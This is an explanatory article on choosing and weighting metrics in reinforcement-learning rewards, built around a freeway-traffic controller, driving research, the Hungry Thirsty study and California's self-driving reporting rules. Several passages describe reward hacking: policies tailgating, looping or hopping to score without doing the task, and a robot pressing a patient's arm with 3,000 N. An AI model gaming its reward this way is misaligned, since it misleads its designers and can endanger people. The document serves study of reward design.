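# Choosing and justifying the performance metrics in a reinforcement-learning reward

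## What it means for a metric to be part of the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Engineers train the program to collect as much reward as possible. The method produced AlphaGo and its successors, which play Go better than any human, and engineers now also use it to fine-tune chatbots and to study how automated cars might smooth traffic. In Go, the reward follows almost directly from the rules, which determine who has won. Traffic has no rule that defines success, so someone has to decide which measured quantities to include in the reward and how much each should count.

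Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, ask designers to put that decision in writing. Their proposed document has an entry for the metrics in the reward, the criteria used to choose them, and the source of those criteria. They mention government agencies, precedent in the field, GitHub repositories and toy environments as possible sources. Even listing the metrics takes some care, because a metric can be part of the reward to very different degrees. A quantity with its own term in the formula may hardly affect what the system learns, while one with no term may dominate.

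### Reward, return and policy

A policy is the rule the program uses to pick an action in each situation, and today it is usually a neural network. A run is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Many designers also discount rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a tutorial on one of the simpler training algorithms, describes the key idea as pushing up the probability of actions that lead to higher return and pushing down the probability of the others. The reward is the only standard of good behaviour in that adjustment, so anything the designers care about but have not turned into reward affects training only by accident.

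The literature uses "performance metric" in two senses. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a function J that gives a whole policy a single score, normally its expected return. Engineers estimate J by averaging the returns from many runs of the policy, and a policy with a higher J counts as better. (Control engineers flip the sign and speak of cost.) Gilbert and colleagues use the term for one quantity inside the reward, such as traffic speed, which Knox and colleagues call an attribute. "Reward metric" is a less ambiguous name for such a quantity. A reward usually contains several reward metrics, and the designer multiplies each by a weight before adding them up.

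### One reward, term by term

Among the examples that Gilbert and colleagues work out is a controller for a freeway exit in California. It sends acceleration advice to automated cars so that they damp stop-and-go waves, the bands of braking that travel backwards through dense traffic. The research behind it is real: Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen, in *Dissipating stop-and-go waves in closed and open networks via deep reinforcement learning*, trained such controllers in simulation, using the open-source Project Flow software. The deployment on State Route 24, with the state transport department in charge, is hypothetical. At time t the controller receives the reward

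r(t) = |v_des| − |v_des − v(t)| − α Σ max(h_max − h_i(t), 0)

Here v(t) is the speed of the traffic as a whole and v_des is the desired speed, 25 m/s or 90 km/h. The time headway h_i(t) is the gap, in seconds, between automated car i and the vehicle ahead of it. The threshold h_max is 1 s, the weight α is 0.1, and the sum is over all automated cars the controller directs.

If traffic moves at 20 m/s and two automated cars follow at gaps of 0.6 s and 1.4 s, the speed term subtracts 5 points. The first car's gap is 0.4 s below the one-second threshold, which subtracts another 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The second car's gap is above the threshold and adds no penalty. The reward is 25 − 5 − 0.04 = 19.96.

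Four hundredths of a point is very little compared with twenty, so following distance has almost no effect on this reward. The weight α sets how gaps trade off against speed. When a car gives up a full second of gap, the reward falls by 0.1 points, the same as when traffic slows by 0.1 m/s. Ten cars with no gap at all lower it by 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1 point, the same as 1 m/s of lost speed. If a policy could gain 1.1 m/s by running ten cars almost bumper to bumper without a crash, it would score higher.

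A weight of 0.1 does not always have so little effect. Gilbert and colleagues also document MovieLens, a film-recommendation site at the University of Minnesota, which ranks films by 0.9 times the predicted rating plus 0.1 times recent popularity. Its designers first rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1, so popularity can contribute at most a tenth of the maximum score. In the traffic formula, the 0.1 multiplies a term in seconds that is weighed against a term in metres per second, so readers have to work out typical values for each term before they can judge the weight's importance.

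The shape of a term matters too. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) addresses much the same problem with a headway penalty that steepens as the gap closes. Before weighting, shrinking the gap from 1 s to 0.9 s adds about half a point to the penalty, while shrinking it from 0.1 s to zero adds about 44, bringing the penalty to its full 100. In the Project Flow reward, every tenth of a second below the threshold adds the same 0.01 to the penalty. A car could also damp the waves safely by driving at a constant low speed, as the 2020 paper notes, so a reward for this task needs a speed term as well.

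### Collisions, which have no term

No term in the Project Flow formula measures collisions. A collision reduces the total reward only by ending the simulated run and cutting off later rewards. The constant 25 at the front of the formula is there to keep the reward positive in moving traffic, so that a longer run yields more total reward.

A full run lasts 3,600 s in steps of 0.2 s, which makes 18,000 steps (the published example gives 1,800 by mistake). If a run earning 19.96 points a step ends in a crash halfway through, it loses the remaining 9,000 steps, or about 180,000 points of undiscounted return. With the example's discount factor of 0.999, the lost rewards are worth about 20,000 points at the moment of the crash, still a thousand times the reward for a single step. Crash avoidance therefore far outweighs following distance, even though only following distance has a term in the reward.

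Penalizing collisions this way has odd consequences. A crash one second (five steps) before the scheduled end of a run loses about 100 points, and a scrape always loses as many points as a pile-up. The penalty also deters crashes only because of the constant. Without it, every step would score zero or less (−5.04 in the example above), and a policy that crashed immediately could get a higher return than one that drove carefully for an hour.

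Gilbert and colleagues list the constant as the first of three performance metrics, but a constant measures nothing. By including it, the designers reward the length of the run. In the same example, collisions and near misses are the most important reason to review the deployed system, yet a near miss at 0.2 s reduces the reward by 0.08 points for each step it lasts.

### Reward metrics, tuning metrics and oversight metrics

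Designers measure many quantities that they leave out of the reward. Gilbert and colleagues ask them to report any of these that they use to tune the system, alongside the reward metrics. A separate entry covers oversight metrics, which the operator or an outside body monitors. Designers must explain why these metrics are outside the reward and why they need monitoring.

MovieLens has all three kinds of metric. Predicted rating and popularity are its reward metrics in a loose sense, because the site ranks films with a repeatedly retrained prediction model rather than with reinforcement learning proper. Its tuning metrics are accuracy, the diversity of the resulting lists and a few other properties, which its researchers use to compare candidate models on stored data. They also monitor the number of users, ratings and logins without trying to optimise them.

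In practice, reward, tuning and oversight metrics differ in what makes them change. Training optimizes a reward metric directly, through many small adjustments to the policy, each made to raise the return. A tuning metric improves because the designer trains several versions and keeps the one that does best on it. This also optimizes the metric, but more slowly, and the designer can notice if something looks wrong. Nothing directly optimizes an oversight metric. It changes as a side effect of training and tuning, until somebody reads it and decides to act.

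For the traffic controller, the example lists six quantities that the engineers analyse but do not reward.

| Quantity | Better when | Nearest thing in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput: vehicles leaving the controlled stretch per hour | Higher | None; tends to rise with speed |
| Density: vehicles per metre of road | Lower | None; the headway term covers only automated cars |
| Average speed | Higher | The speed term, up to 25 m/s |
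| Average time a vehicle spends in the region | Lower | The speed term, indirectly |
| Longest time any one vehicle spends in the region | Lower | None |
| Length of the run before a collision | Longer | The constant v_des |

Two of the six metrics, average speed and run length, are in the reward in another form. Throughput is a better example of a metric that improves without being rewarded directly. In simulations by Kreidieh and colleagues, throughput rose by 13% and vehicle speeds almost doubled as the share of automated cars went from zero to 10%. The reward had no term for throughput, but on that road faster traffic also meant higher throughput. Such a link can fail for part of the traffic, as it does for diesel vehicles in the invented history of the Route 24 controller.

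The reward does less to limit the longest time spent by any one vehicle. If v(t) is an average over fifty vehicles, one can stand still at the ramp while the rest travel at 25 m/s, and the reward falls by only half a point. The return therefore barely reflects that driver's delay.

These labels describe how people use a quantity, so a quantity's label can change when its use does. If the engineers began choosing between trained controllers by their throughput, throughput would become a tuning metric, even if the document listed it under another heading. Gilbert and colleagues therefore ask designers to reconsider the division between performance and oversight metrics each time they update the document.

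### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The true objective is what the people concerned want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here it includes traffic without stop-and-go waves, but the waves appear in neither the reward nor the table above. Engineers judge them by eye from graphs of each vehicle's position over time. Speed and headway are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for part of the true objective.

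A sensible proxy can still mislead. Penalising short gaps between cars is reasonable because they are a known trigger of stop-and-go waves, but the penalty can also discourage good traffic flow. In *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation*, Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues (2025) trained cars on a simulated ring road. Most of the cars settled at minimal gaps, while a single "buffer" car kept a larger one and absorbed the disturbances. The researchers then showed, in a simplified mathematical model, that this uneven arrangement gives the best overall flow, even though a penalty on every short gap would count against it.

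Goodhart's law is the general warning that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites his essay on British monetary management. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A text generator can give three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability (weight 0.6) with an irrelevant feature (weight 0.4) on which the rare third answer scores highest, and the three rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before training, the reward looks like a decent guide, since the better of the two common answers also gets the higher reward. Training that fully maximises the reward leaves only the third answer, which raises the average reward from about 0.55 to 0.64 but lowers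 the average acceptability from about 0.74 to 0.4.

How much harm a proxy does depends on how strongly training optimises it. When chatbots are trained on a learned model of human preference, the learned reward usually keeps climbing while real preference levels off and may then decline (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows formally that, among idealised agents, a sufficiently capable one that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. Even a crude proxy can improve on present performance, however, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Because this result is about a theoretical model, a traffic engineer cannot use it to work out where that limit lies.

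Reward hacking is behaviour that scores high on the reward and low on the true objective. The bumper-to-bumper policy described earlier would qualify if the people on the road want to keep their distance. Some researchers define reward hacking more narrowly. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Skalse and colleagues say it occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy makes expected performance under the true reward strictly worse.

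### Reward shaping

Some terms are in a reward only to help the system learn. If the goal is far away, an untrained policy may almost never reach it and so has nothing to learn from. Designers then add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the risk with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 at the goal. If designers add 3 points for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 points while a move back still loses 1. Going forward and back gains a point every time, without limit, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Researchers had the same problem in 1998, when a simulated bicycle they were training rode in circles around its starting point.

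Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Suppose there is no discounting and the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each position. A move forward earns 3 extra points and a move back loses them, so the round trip still costs 2 points, as it did before shaping. Over a full run, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the total added reward is the last potential minus the first, whichever route the bicycle took. Extra rewards of any other form may change the best policies, unless the designer knows more about the task. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several algorithms this method has the same effect as starting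 with better estimates of how much each action is worth. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes in robotics have relied on simpler shaping, which doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

Shaping terms are not always easy to identify. Knox and colleagues advise designers to measure outcomes and let the learner work out how to achieve them, but they concede that the distinction is less clear when nobody has written down the true objective. The headway penalty in the Project Flow reward is an example. If it is there because short gaps set off waves, it is shaping, a hint about how to prevent them. The guarantee does not cover it, because it depends on the current gap and not on a difference in potential, so a small weight is a reasonable way to limit the damage. But Gilbert and colleagues also describe the term as maintaining safe following distances.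 If people want the distance for its own sake, a penalty as small as 0.1 m/s for each missing second is hard to defend.

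## How designers choose metrics in practice

The recommended way to choose reward metrics is to name the people the system will affect, list the outcomes they care about, find a measure for each outcome, and combine the measures into one number. Textbooks cover this only briefly. Sutton and Barto's standard text on reinforcement learning has four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance metric exists yet, by Knox and colleagues' count.

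Knox and colleagues count passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, and nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents among those a self-driving car affects. They list eight outcomes: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obeying the law, fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience, and effects on the world outside the car. How much each interest matters varies by manufacturer and region, so an ideal designer might need many different rewards for the same car.

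Deciding which people to consider is already a value judgement. *Designing Reward Functions*, a class exercise from an introductory Harvard course, has students design a ride-hailing service that matches drivers with customers and sets prices. The candidate rewards are the company's income, drivers' hourly pay, the number of rides per hour and (to be minimised) the total distance travelled. Students have to work out whose interests each reward favours or ignores. All four are easy to measure, but they would produce very different services, and one that only minimised distance would give no rides at all.

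### Outcomes rather than means

The main rule for choosing metrics is to measure outcomes, not the means of reaching them. Russell and Norvig, in the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, advise designers to base metrics on what they want to happen in the environment, not on how they think the program should behave. Sutton and Barto tell designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They would put knowledge about good driving into the initial policy or the initial estimates of future return.

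The rule exists because training can raise any metric at the expense of the others. This can be a good trade if the metrics are all outcomes people want. A penalty on fuel use could in principle discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but this should almost never happen with correct weights, because the penalty for a collision would be so much larger. Correct weights don't give the same protection when a metric measures a means to an outcome. One team in the review by Knox and colleagues penalised lane changes, so a car trained on their reward would lose points for moving away from an erratic driver. Another team rewarded cars in a racing game for staying near the middle of the track, and reported that this was partly why the cars missed the best racing lines.

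*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that Sutton and Barto make an exception to their own rule when they add an exploration bonus to the reward in one of their example programs.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) advises designers to be specific about how the system is meant to reach the outcome, because of reward hacking. This advice is close to the rule, despite seeming opposed to it, because a means for one person can be an outcome for another. If a car takes a short cut past a school, the route is only a means for the passenger, but the danger and noise are outcomes for the people who live there. A designer who follows the rule would add a metric for those harms. If nobody can measure them, restricting the route may be the best proxy available.

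### Progress, the law and passenger experience

Knox and colleagues tried to turn three of their eight outcomes into metrics, and ran into trouble with each.

Progress to the destination is harder to measure than it looks. The obvious metric is the share of the route that the car covers in each time step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. Suppose one car always stops halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Over ten trips of 10 km, the first car leaves ten passengers 5 km short of their destinations and scores 10 × 0.5 = 5. The second delivers five passengers, leaves five where they were, and scores 5 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 5. The scores are equal, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels.

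The metric fails because it gives every kilometre the same value. A passenger is usually worst off when the car stops far from both the starting point and the destination. If the designer scored a halfway stop at −0.5, the halfway car would total −5 and the cancelling car would still total 5. But the right score depends on the passenger's plans. Someone on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or just want a snack, and the car is unlikely to know which. Knox and colleagues suggest that passengers could choose to tell the car when a trip is especially important. Rewarding only arrival would also give the two cars different totals, but it would score a stop around the corner from the destination no higher than one halfway.

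A designer could define obeying the law as minimising the penalties for breaking it. These include fines, hours spent dealing with police and courts, and possibly time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. They also leave out harm to other people and the cost of enforcement. If the designer adds these, some of the harm may be counted twice because it is already in the collision metric. The designer also needs a machine-readable version of the traffic laws and penalties for every region. If the reward uses fines, the trained car would park illegally whenever the fine was smaller than the gain.

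Passenger experience matters because a safe ride can still be frightening. When a driver brakes later than a passenger would, the passenger briefly wonders whether the driver has seen the obstacle, and a collision metric doesn't measure that worry. The designer could average passengers' ratings from the end of each ride, but self-reports are biased and frequent surveys may be a nuisance. Knox and colleagues suggest observing whether passengers use the service again. That avoids the survey, but people also come back because a service is cheap or because they have no alternative. The researchers are confident that passenger experience belongs in the reward, but they leave open how to measure it.

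### Adding the measures up

A weighted sum requires designers to compare quantities in different units. Harvard's exercise includes an equally weighted sum of the company's earnings, the drivers' earnings and the number of rides per hour. The effect of equal weights depends on the units. Here they make one extra ride per hour worth one dollar, but they would make it worth one cent if the designer counted the money in cents.

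Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without separate weights. Some outcomes are easier to price than they expected, because government agencies already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. For others, the designer would estimate what people are willing to pay. Outsiders can understand and dispute these prices, but richer people can usually pay more for the same comfort, so the designer still has to decide whose interests count.

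Some outcomes are valuable only together, and a weighted sum can't express that, whatever the weights. Suppose a trip succeeds only if the car arrives without a collision. The table compares three imaginary policies, with half a point each for arriving and for avoiding a collision.

| Policy | Trips that arrive | Trips without a collision | Average weighted sum | Share of successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
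| Stays parked | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 0% |
| Always arrives, but always hits something on the way | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0% |
| Half the trips are perfect; on the rest the car crashes and never arrives | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

Only the last policy ever succeeds, yet all three get the same score. Changing the weights doesn't help. If arriving earns a points and avoiding a collision earns b points, the parked car scores b, the car that arrives but always hits something scores a, and the last policy scores (a + b)/2. That is the average of the other two scores, so at least one of the useless policies always scores at least as high. The designer needs a term that gives points only when the car arrives without a collision. Ending the run at a collision, as in the Project Flow reward, is a cruder solution that makes all later rewards conditional on not having crashed.

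### Tuning until the behaviour looks right

Published driving research differs considerably from the four steps. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. In 13 of them, the reward clearly included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking other vehicles or steering straight at all times. In two more, it arguably did. The reviewers studied ten of the papers closely and found such hints in eight. None of those eight papers separated the hints from the outcomes their authors wanted, or discussed any guarantee that the hints would leave the best policies unchanged.

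Eight groups of authors told the reviewers how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, and changed the weights or terms until the policy satisfied them. The sample is small and covers only research projects, and companies that put cars on the road may work differently. But Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners from across reinforcement learning, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

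The four-step procedure sets each weight according to how much people value an outcome. Trial and error instead yields whatever weight produced acceptable behaviour with one algorithm, in one simulator, after a certain amount of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final policy for longer than any of the trial versions, so the reward is used in conditions where nobody has tested it. Tuning can also bias research comparisons in a team's favour if the team adjusts the reward until its own algorithm does well and then runs a competitor's algorithm on the same reward.

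Part of this practice is easy to defend, because watching a trained system can teach designers what they want. A designer may not think of late braking as a problem until a car that never crashes frightens its passengers. Knox and colleagues accept such revisions if the designer changes the reward only to match the new understanding of a good trip. They also accept tuning a shaping reward if the designer keeps it separate from the true reward. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed them.

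*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what designers want, not as a full definition, because designers write it with particular training situations in mind. The system infers which true objectives are consistent with that evidence and acts cautiously in new situations where those objectives conflict. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) instead proposes searching for situations that expose flaws in the current reward, so that the designer can revise it. In one case, the simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with just two other vehicles. Choosing situations this way led to better rewards than choosing them at random or by apparent difficulty. However, the designer in these tests was simulated and had a fixed true reward, so the results don't show how well people learn from such cases.

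It can be hard to tell whether a designer is learning about the objective or just fitting the reward to the algorithm. One way to check is to imagine switching to another algorithm. A penalty for late braking would still make sense, but there might be no reason to keep a weight that the designer doubled because training had stalled.

### An experiment with thirty designers

Booth and colleagues tested what happens when a reward is used with a different algorithm, and also watched people design rewards. They used Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated world on a square grid with food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the program can move, eat or drink. It counts as fed only if it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible fed. A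 reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

First, the researchers tested 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by the number of fed steps over all of training, then changed a setting and ranked them again. The correlations between rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. One reward gave 0.1 when the program was neither hungry nor thirsty and subtracted 1 otherwise. It led to about 12,600 fed steps out of a possible 400,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,300 with a discount factor of 0.8.

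Rewards also transferred poorly between algorithms. The researchers trained four algorithms on each of 107 rewards written by people. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the correlation between the rewards' rankings was between −0.08 and 0.13. The sixth pair, A2C and the related PPO, had a correlation of 0.25. For both of these, the best reward was the true objective, one point for each fed step. One reward averaged about 139,000 fed steps out of a possible million with the DDQN algorithm, but about 15,000 with A2C.

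At least some rewards are good for one algorithm and nearly useless for another. Some of the disagreement between rankings may be noise, since each score is an average of only ten training runs, but the differences persisted when the researchers repeated the most extreme cases up to 1,000 times.

For the second part of the study, the researchers recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could earn a $10 bonus if their program finished in the top ten. They tried about four rewards on average. Nearly all (97%) added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the count of fed steps alone.

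When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards were correct, meaning that the best policy under the reward was as good as the best policy under the true objective. Only 14 were correct when the food and water were in opposite corners. The researchers calculated the best policy for each reward directly, so the failures came from the rewards, not from poor training.

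Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to a habit shared by 83% of the participants, who ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a number without working out how the numbers would add up over a run. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, even though the order looks sensible. A program that stays at the water collects 0.3 at most steps, while one that goes for food risks becoming thirsty on the way and receiving −1 per step until it gets back. Another participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for it, and that reward failed when the food and water were far apart.

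Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their rewards to their algorithm or settings. This percentage covers only the 22 people who tried several rewards and whose final one worked at least in the easy layouts. The researchers tested all of each person's rewards with three standard algorithms instead of the person's own. They counted overfitting when an earlier, discarded reward beat the final one by more than 20,000 fed steps with any of the three. This is a fairly low threshold, since over 5,000 runs it amounts to four steps per 200-step run. Some of the gaps were much larger. One person discarded a reward that reached about 138,000 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that reached about 1,000.

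The study covers a single toy task, and most of its participants were students working under a time limit. The researchers also made the task easier than usual by telling participants the true objective. Designers who have to discover the objective as they go could gain more from trial and error, but they also have no reliable score for detecting when a reward has gone wrong. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the problem and one that can be adjusted to help a particular algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second freely and judge the results by the first.

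### Automating the trial and error

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, studies the same loop with a language model in place of the human designer. The model writes several rewards as code. The software trains a policy on each one, scores the policies, and returns the results to the model, which then tries again. The researchers compared six published versions of this loop on 21 simulated robot tasks, from opening drawers to feeding a patient. Most searches trained 40 policies each, in five rounds of eight.

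The results weaken the criticism of trial and error in one respect, because they show that feedback can help. On three tabletop tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up an object and placing it), generating 16 rewards at once did worse than generating them over several rounds with feedback. On the other seven, the choice between the two methods made little difference. The researchers also built their own loop, mostly from simple components, and it outperformed all six published versions overall, even on tasks they hadn't used to develop it.

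But ideas about how to improve the loop did not transfer well. The researchers tested 30 design choices across several methods and nine tasks, and only four clearly helped. One of these was to keep the version of the policy that had earned the most reward during training, rather than the last one. Many of the others, including several of the researchers' own ideas, had small or inconclusive effects. Booth and colleagues found that rewards often fail to carry over to a new algorithm, and in this study the same seems to be true of methods for designing rewards.

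The language model's rewards did not move closer to the benchmark's own hand-written reward, which the researchers hid from the model. They measured distance on a scale where 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On the tabletop tasks, the language model's rewards were already fairly close, at 0.2 to 0.3. Over five rounds, the average distance rose slightly for all four methods measured. Across 40 combinations of method and task, it fell significantly once and rose ten times. Rewards closer to the benchmark's were no more likely to produce high-scoring policies.

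This would be expected if trial and error mainly fits the reward to the learning algorithm, but it isn't proof. The benchmark's reward is itself a proxy, so moving away from it doesn't necessarily mean moving away from what people want. The researchers also used one learning algorithm for each group of tasks and never tried a finished reward with a different algorithm, so they did not repeat the central test by Booth and colleagues. Their evidence about human designers is also indirect, because a language model made all the revisions.

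The paper confirms that tuning can raise the score without producing the behaviour people want. Two authors watched 257 video clips of trained robots and rated how fully each robot had completed its task and how natural its movements looked. On the two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the full score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The authors then hand-wrote two simple programs that earned similar scores by making the robot hop backwards or rock in place. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

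There were only two raters, both of them authors, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. Still, few people would want the robot that scratches with that much force. A designer learns from such a failure that the force on the patient's arm is itself an outcome that matters and that the reward should include it.

Watching the robot may not reveal this, though. On the tabletop tasks, the raters' judgements of completion correlated well with the benchmark scores (0.78). On the patient-care tasks the correlation was only 0.36, because success depends partly on contact and force, which are hard to see on video. A designer who tuned the scratching robot by eye might have stopped tuning once the arm reached the right spot.

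## Metrics taken from government agencies

Government agencies have spent decades measuring some of the outcomes that designers can't judge by watching a trained system, so their publications are an obvious place to look for metrics. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert and three colleagues also give a political reason to involve agencies. Regulators can wait for the outputs of most machine learning and check, for example, whether a model's decisions are fair, but the main risks of reinforcement learning arise earlier, when someone specifies the task. An automated car may need a definition of good traffic flow before it can learn to drive well, and specifying a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy". Gilbert and his colleagues therefore want bodies such as the US Department of Transportation to guide the design of safety-critical systems.

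Most of what agencies publish today is meant for purposes other than reward design, so a designer has to adapt it. A statistic, such as the number of collisions per mile, can become a reward metric, but the designer still has to choose its weight. A legal limit, such as a maximum speed, marks where behaviour becomes unacceptable. A price, such as the money value officials put on preventing a death, can serve as a weight, but the designer still has to measure or predict the number of deaths.

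### Miles per disengagement and miles per collision

From 2014 until new rules in 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, the occasions when the technology failed or a safety driver had to take over. Dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements gives miles per disengagement. Companies also had to report each collision, so analysts could calculate miles per collision too. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the disengagement reports every year. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers the year to November 2025.

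Knox and colleagues point out that each statistic covers only two of the eight outcomes on their list for a self-driving car: distance travelled and one kind of bad event. Neither takes account of how difficult the roads were or how serious the event was. The two can also move in opposite directions when nothing about the car has changed. Suppose two safety drivers each supervise the same software for 100,000 miles, with these invented results:

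| Safety driver | Disengagements | Collisions | Miles per disengagement | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Relaxed | 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 25,000 |

The cautious driver takes over early and prevents three collisions, which makes the software look ten times worse on disengagements and four times better on collisions. A reader can work out what happened from the two figures together, so Knox and colleagues suggest combining them.

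A return is a sum over many steps, so a designer can't use either ratio directly as a reward. The natural substitute is to give points for each mile and subtract points for each event. However, the designer can't determine from the agency's statistic how many miles should offset one event.

A policy that loses points for disengagements would learn to avoid situations where the safety driver takes over. It could do this by driving more safely or by staying on empty roads, where a mile earns as much as a mile through a busy city centre. The penalty would also give the policy no incentive to avoid dangers that develop too fast for anyone to react. If the car hits a cyclist before the safety driver can take over, there may be no disengagement to penalise.

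Subtracting points for collisions would close that gap, but it would penalize a scraped bumper as much as a fatal crash. The policy could still brake violently or run a red light at an empty junction without losing points. Counting only deaths would account for severity, but fatal crashes are so rare that the policy would have almost nothing to learn from.

### What California measures now

California dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real failures. The department had warned in February that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They also never covered cars operating under a commercial deployment permit.

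Autonomous-vehicle companies opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and argued that other metrics were more closely linked to safety, and the California DMV agreed. The DMV also dropped a plan to make companies explain the causes of every hard-braking event because of the work involved. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilisations and hard braking among the new safety metrics, alongside wider collision reporting and total miles travelled.

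These statistics are better for a regulator, but copying them into a reward would create new problems. A hard-braking event occurs when a car slows by at least 3 m/s while braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. These events are worth tracking because needless braking can cause rear-end collisions. Such collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022, according to a study cited in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

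Braking hard is sometimes right. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) when a pedestrian steps out 18 m ahead. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 15² / (2 × 8) ≈ 14 m but triggers a reportable event. If it brakes at 4.9 m/s², it avoids the event but needs about 23 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. A reward that penalizes hard braking would need a much larger penalty for collisions to make the policy brake hard here.

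An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, so a person has to drive or retrieve it. Penalising these stops would encourage a car to keep moving in unclear situations. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. If it had stayed where it was until help arrived, the stop would probably have counted as an immobilisation.

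The system-failure metric covers malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably, so it may leave out reward hacking, which consists of bad decisions by software that is working as designed.

Regulators receive more than incident counts. The California State Assembly describes immobilisation reports that include how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it stopped on railway tracks. These details let an official distinguish a nuisance from a danger, whereas a reward that subtracts one point per stop penalises both equally.

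### Legal limits

A designer can penalize the policy for crossing a legal limit, or impose the limit as a constraint outside the reward. A penalty does not reward the policy for doing better than the law requires. This matters when harm begins well below the limit, as it does with air pollution.

In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered its limit for the annual average of fine particles in outdoor air from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the limit is a policy decision and that air below it can still harm people. The paper cites evidence that deaths rise roughly in proportion to exposure, with no safe threshold, although the EPA has acknowledged more uncertainty below 8 micrograms.

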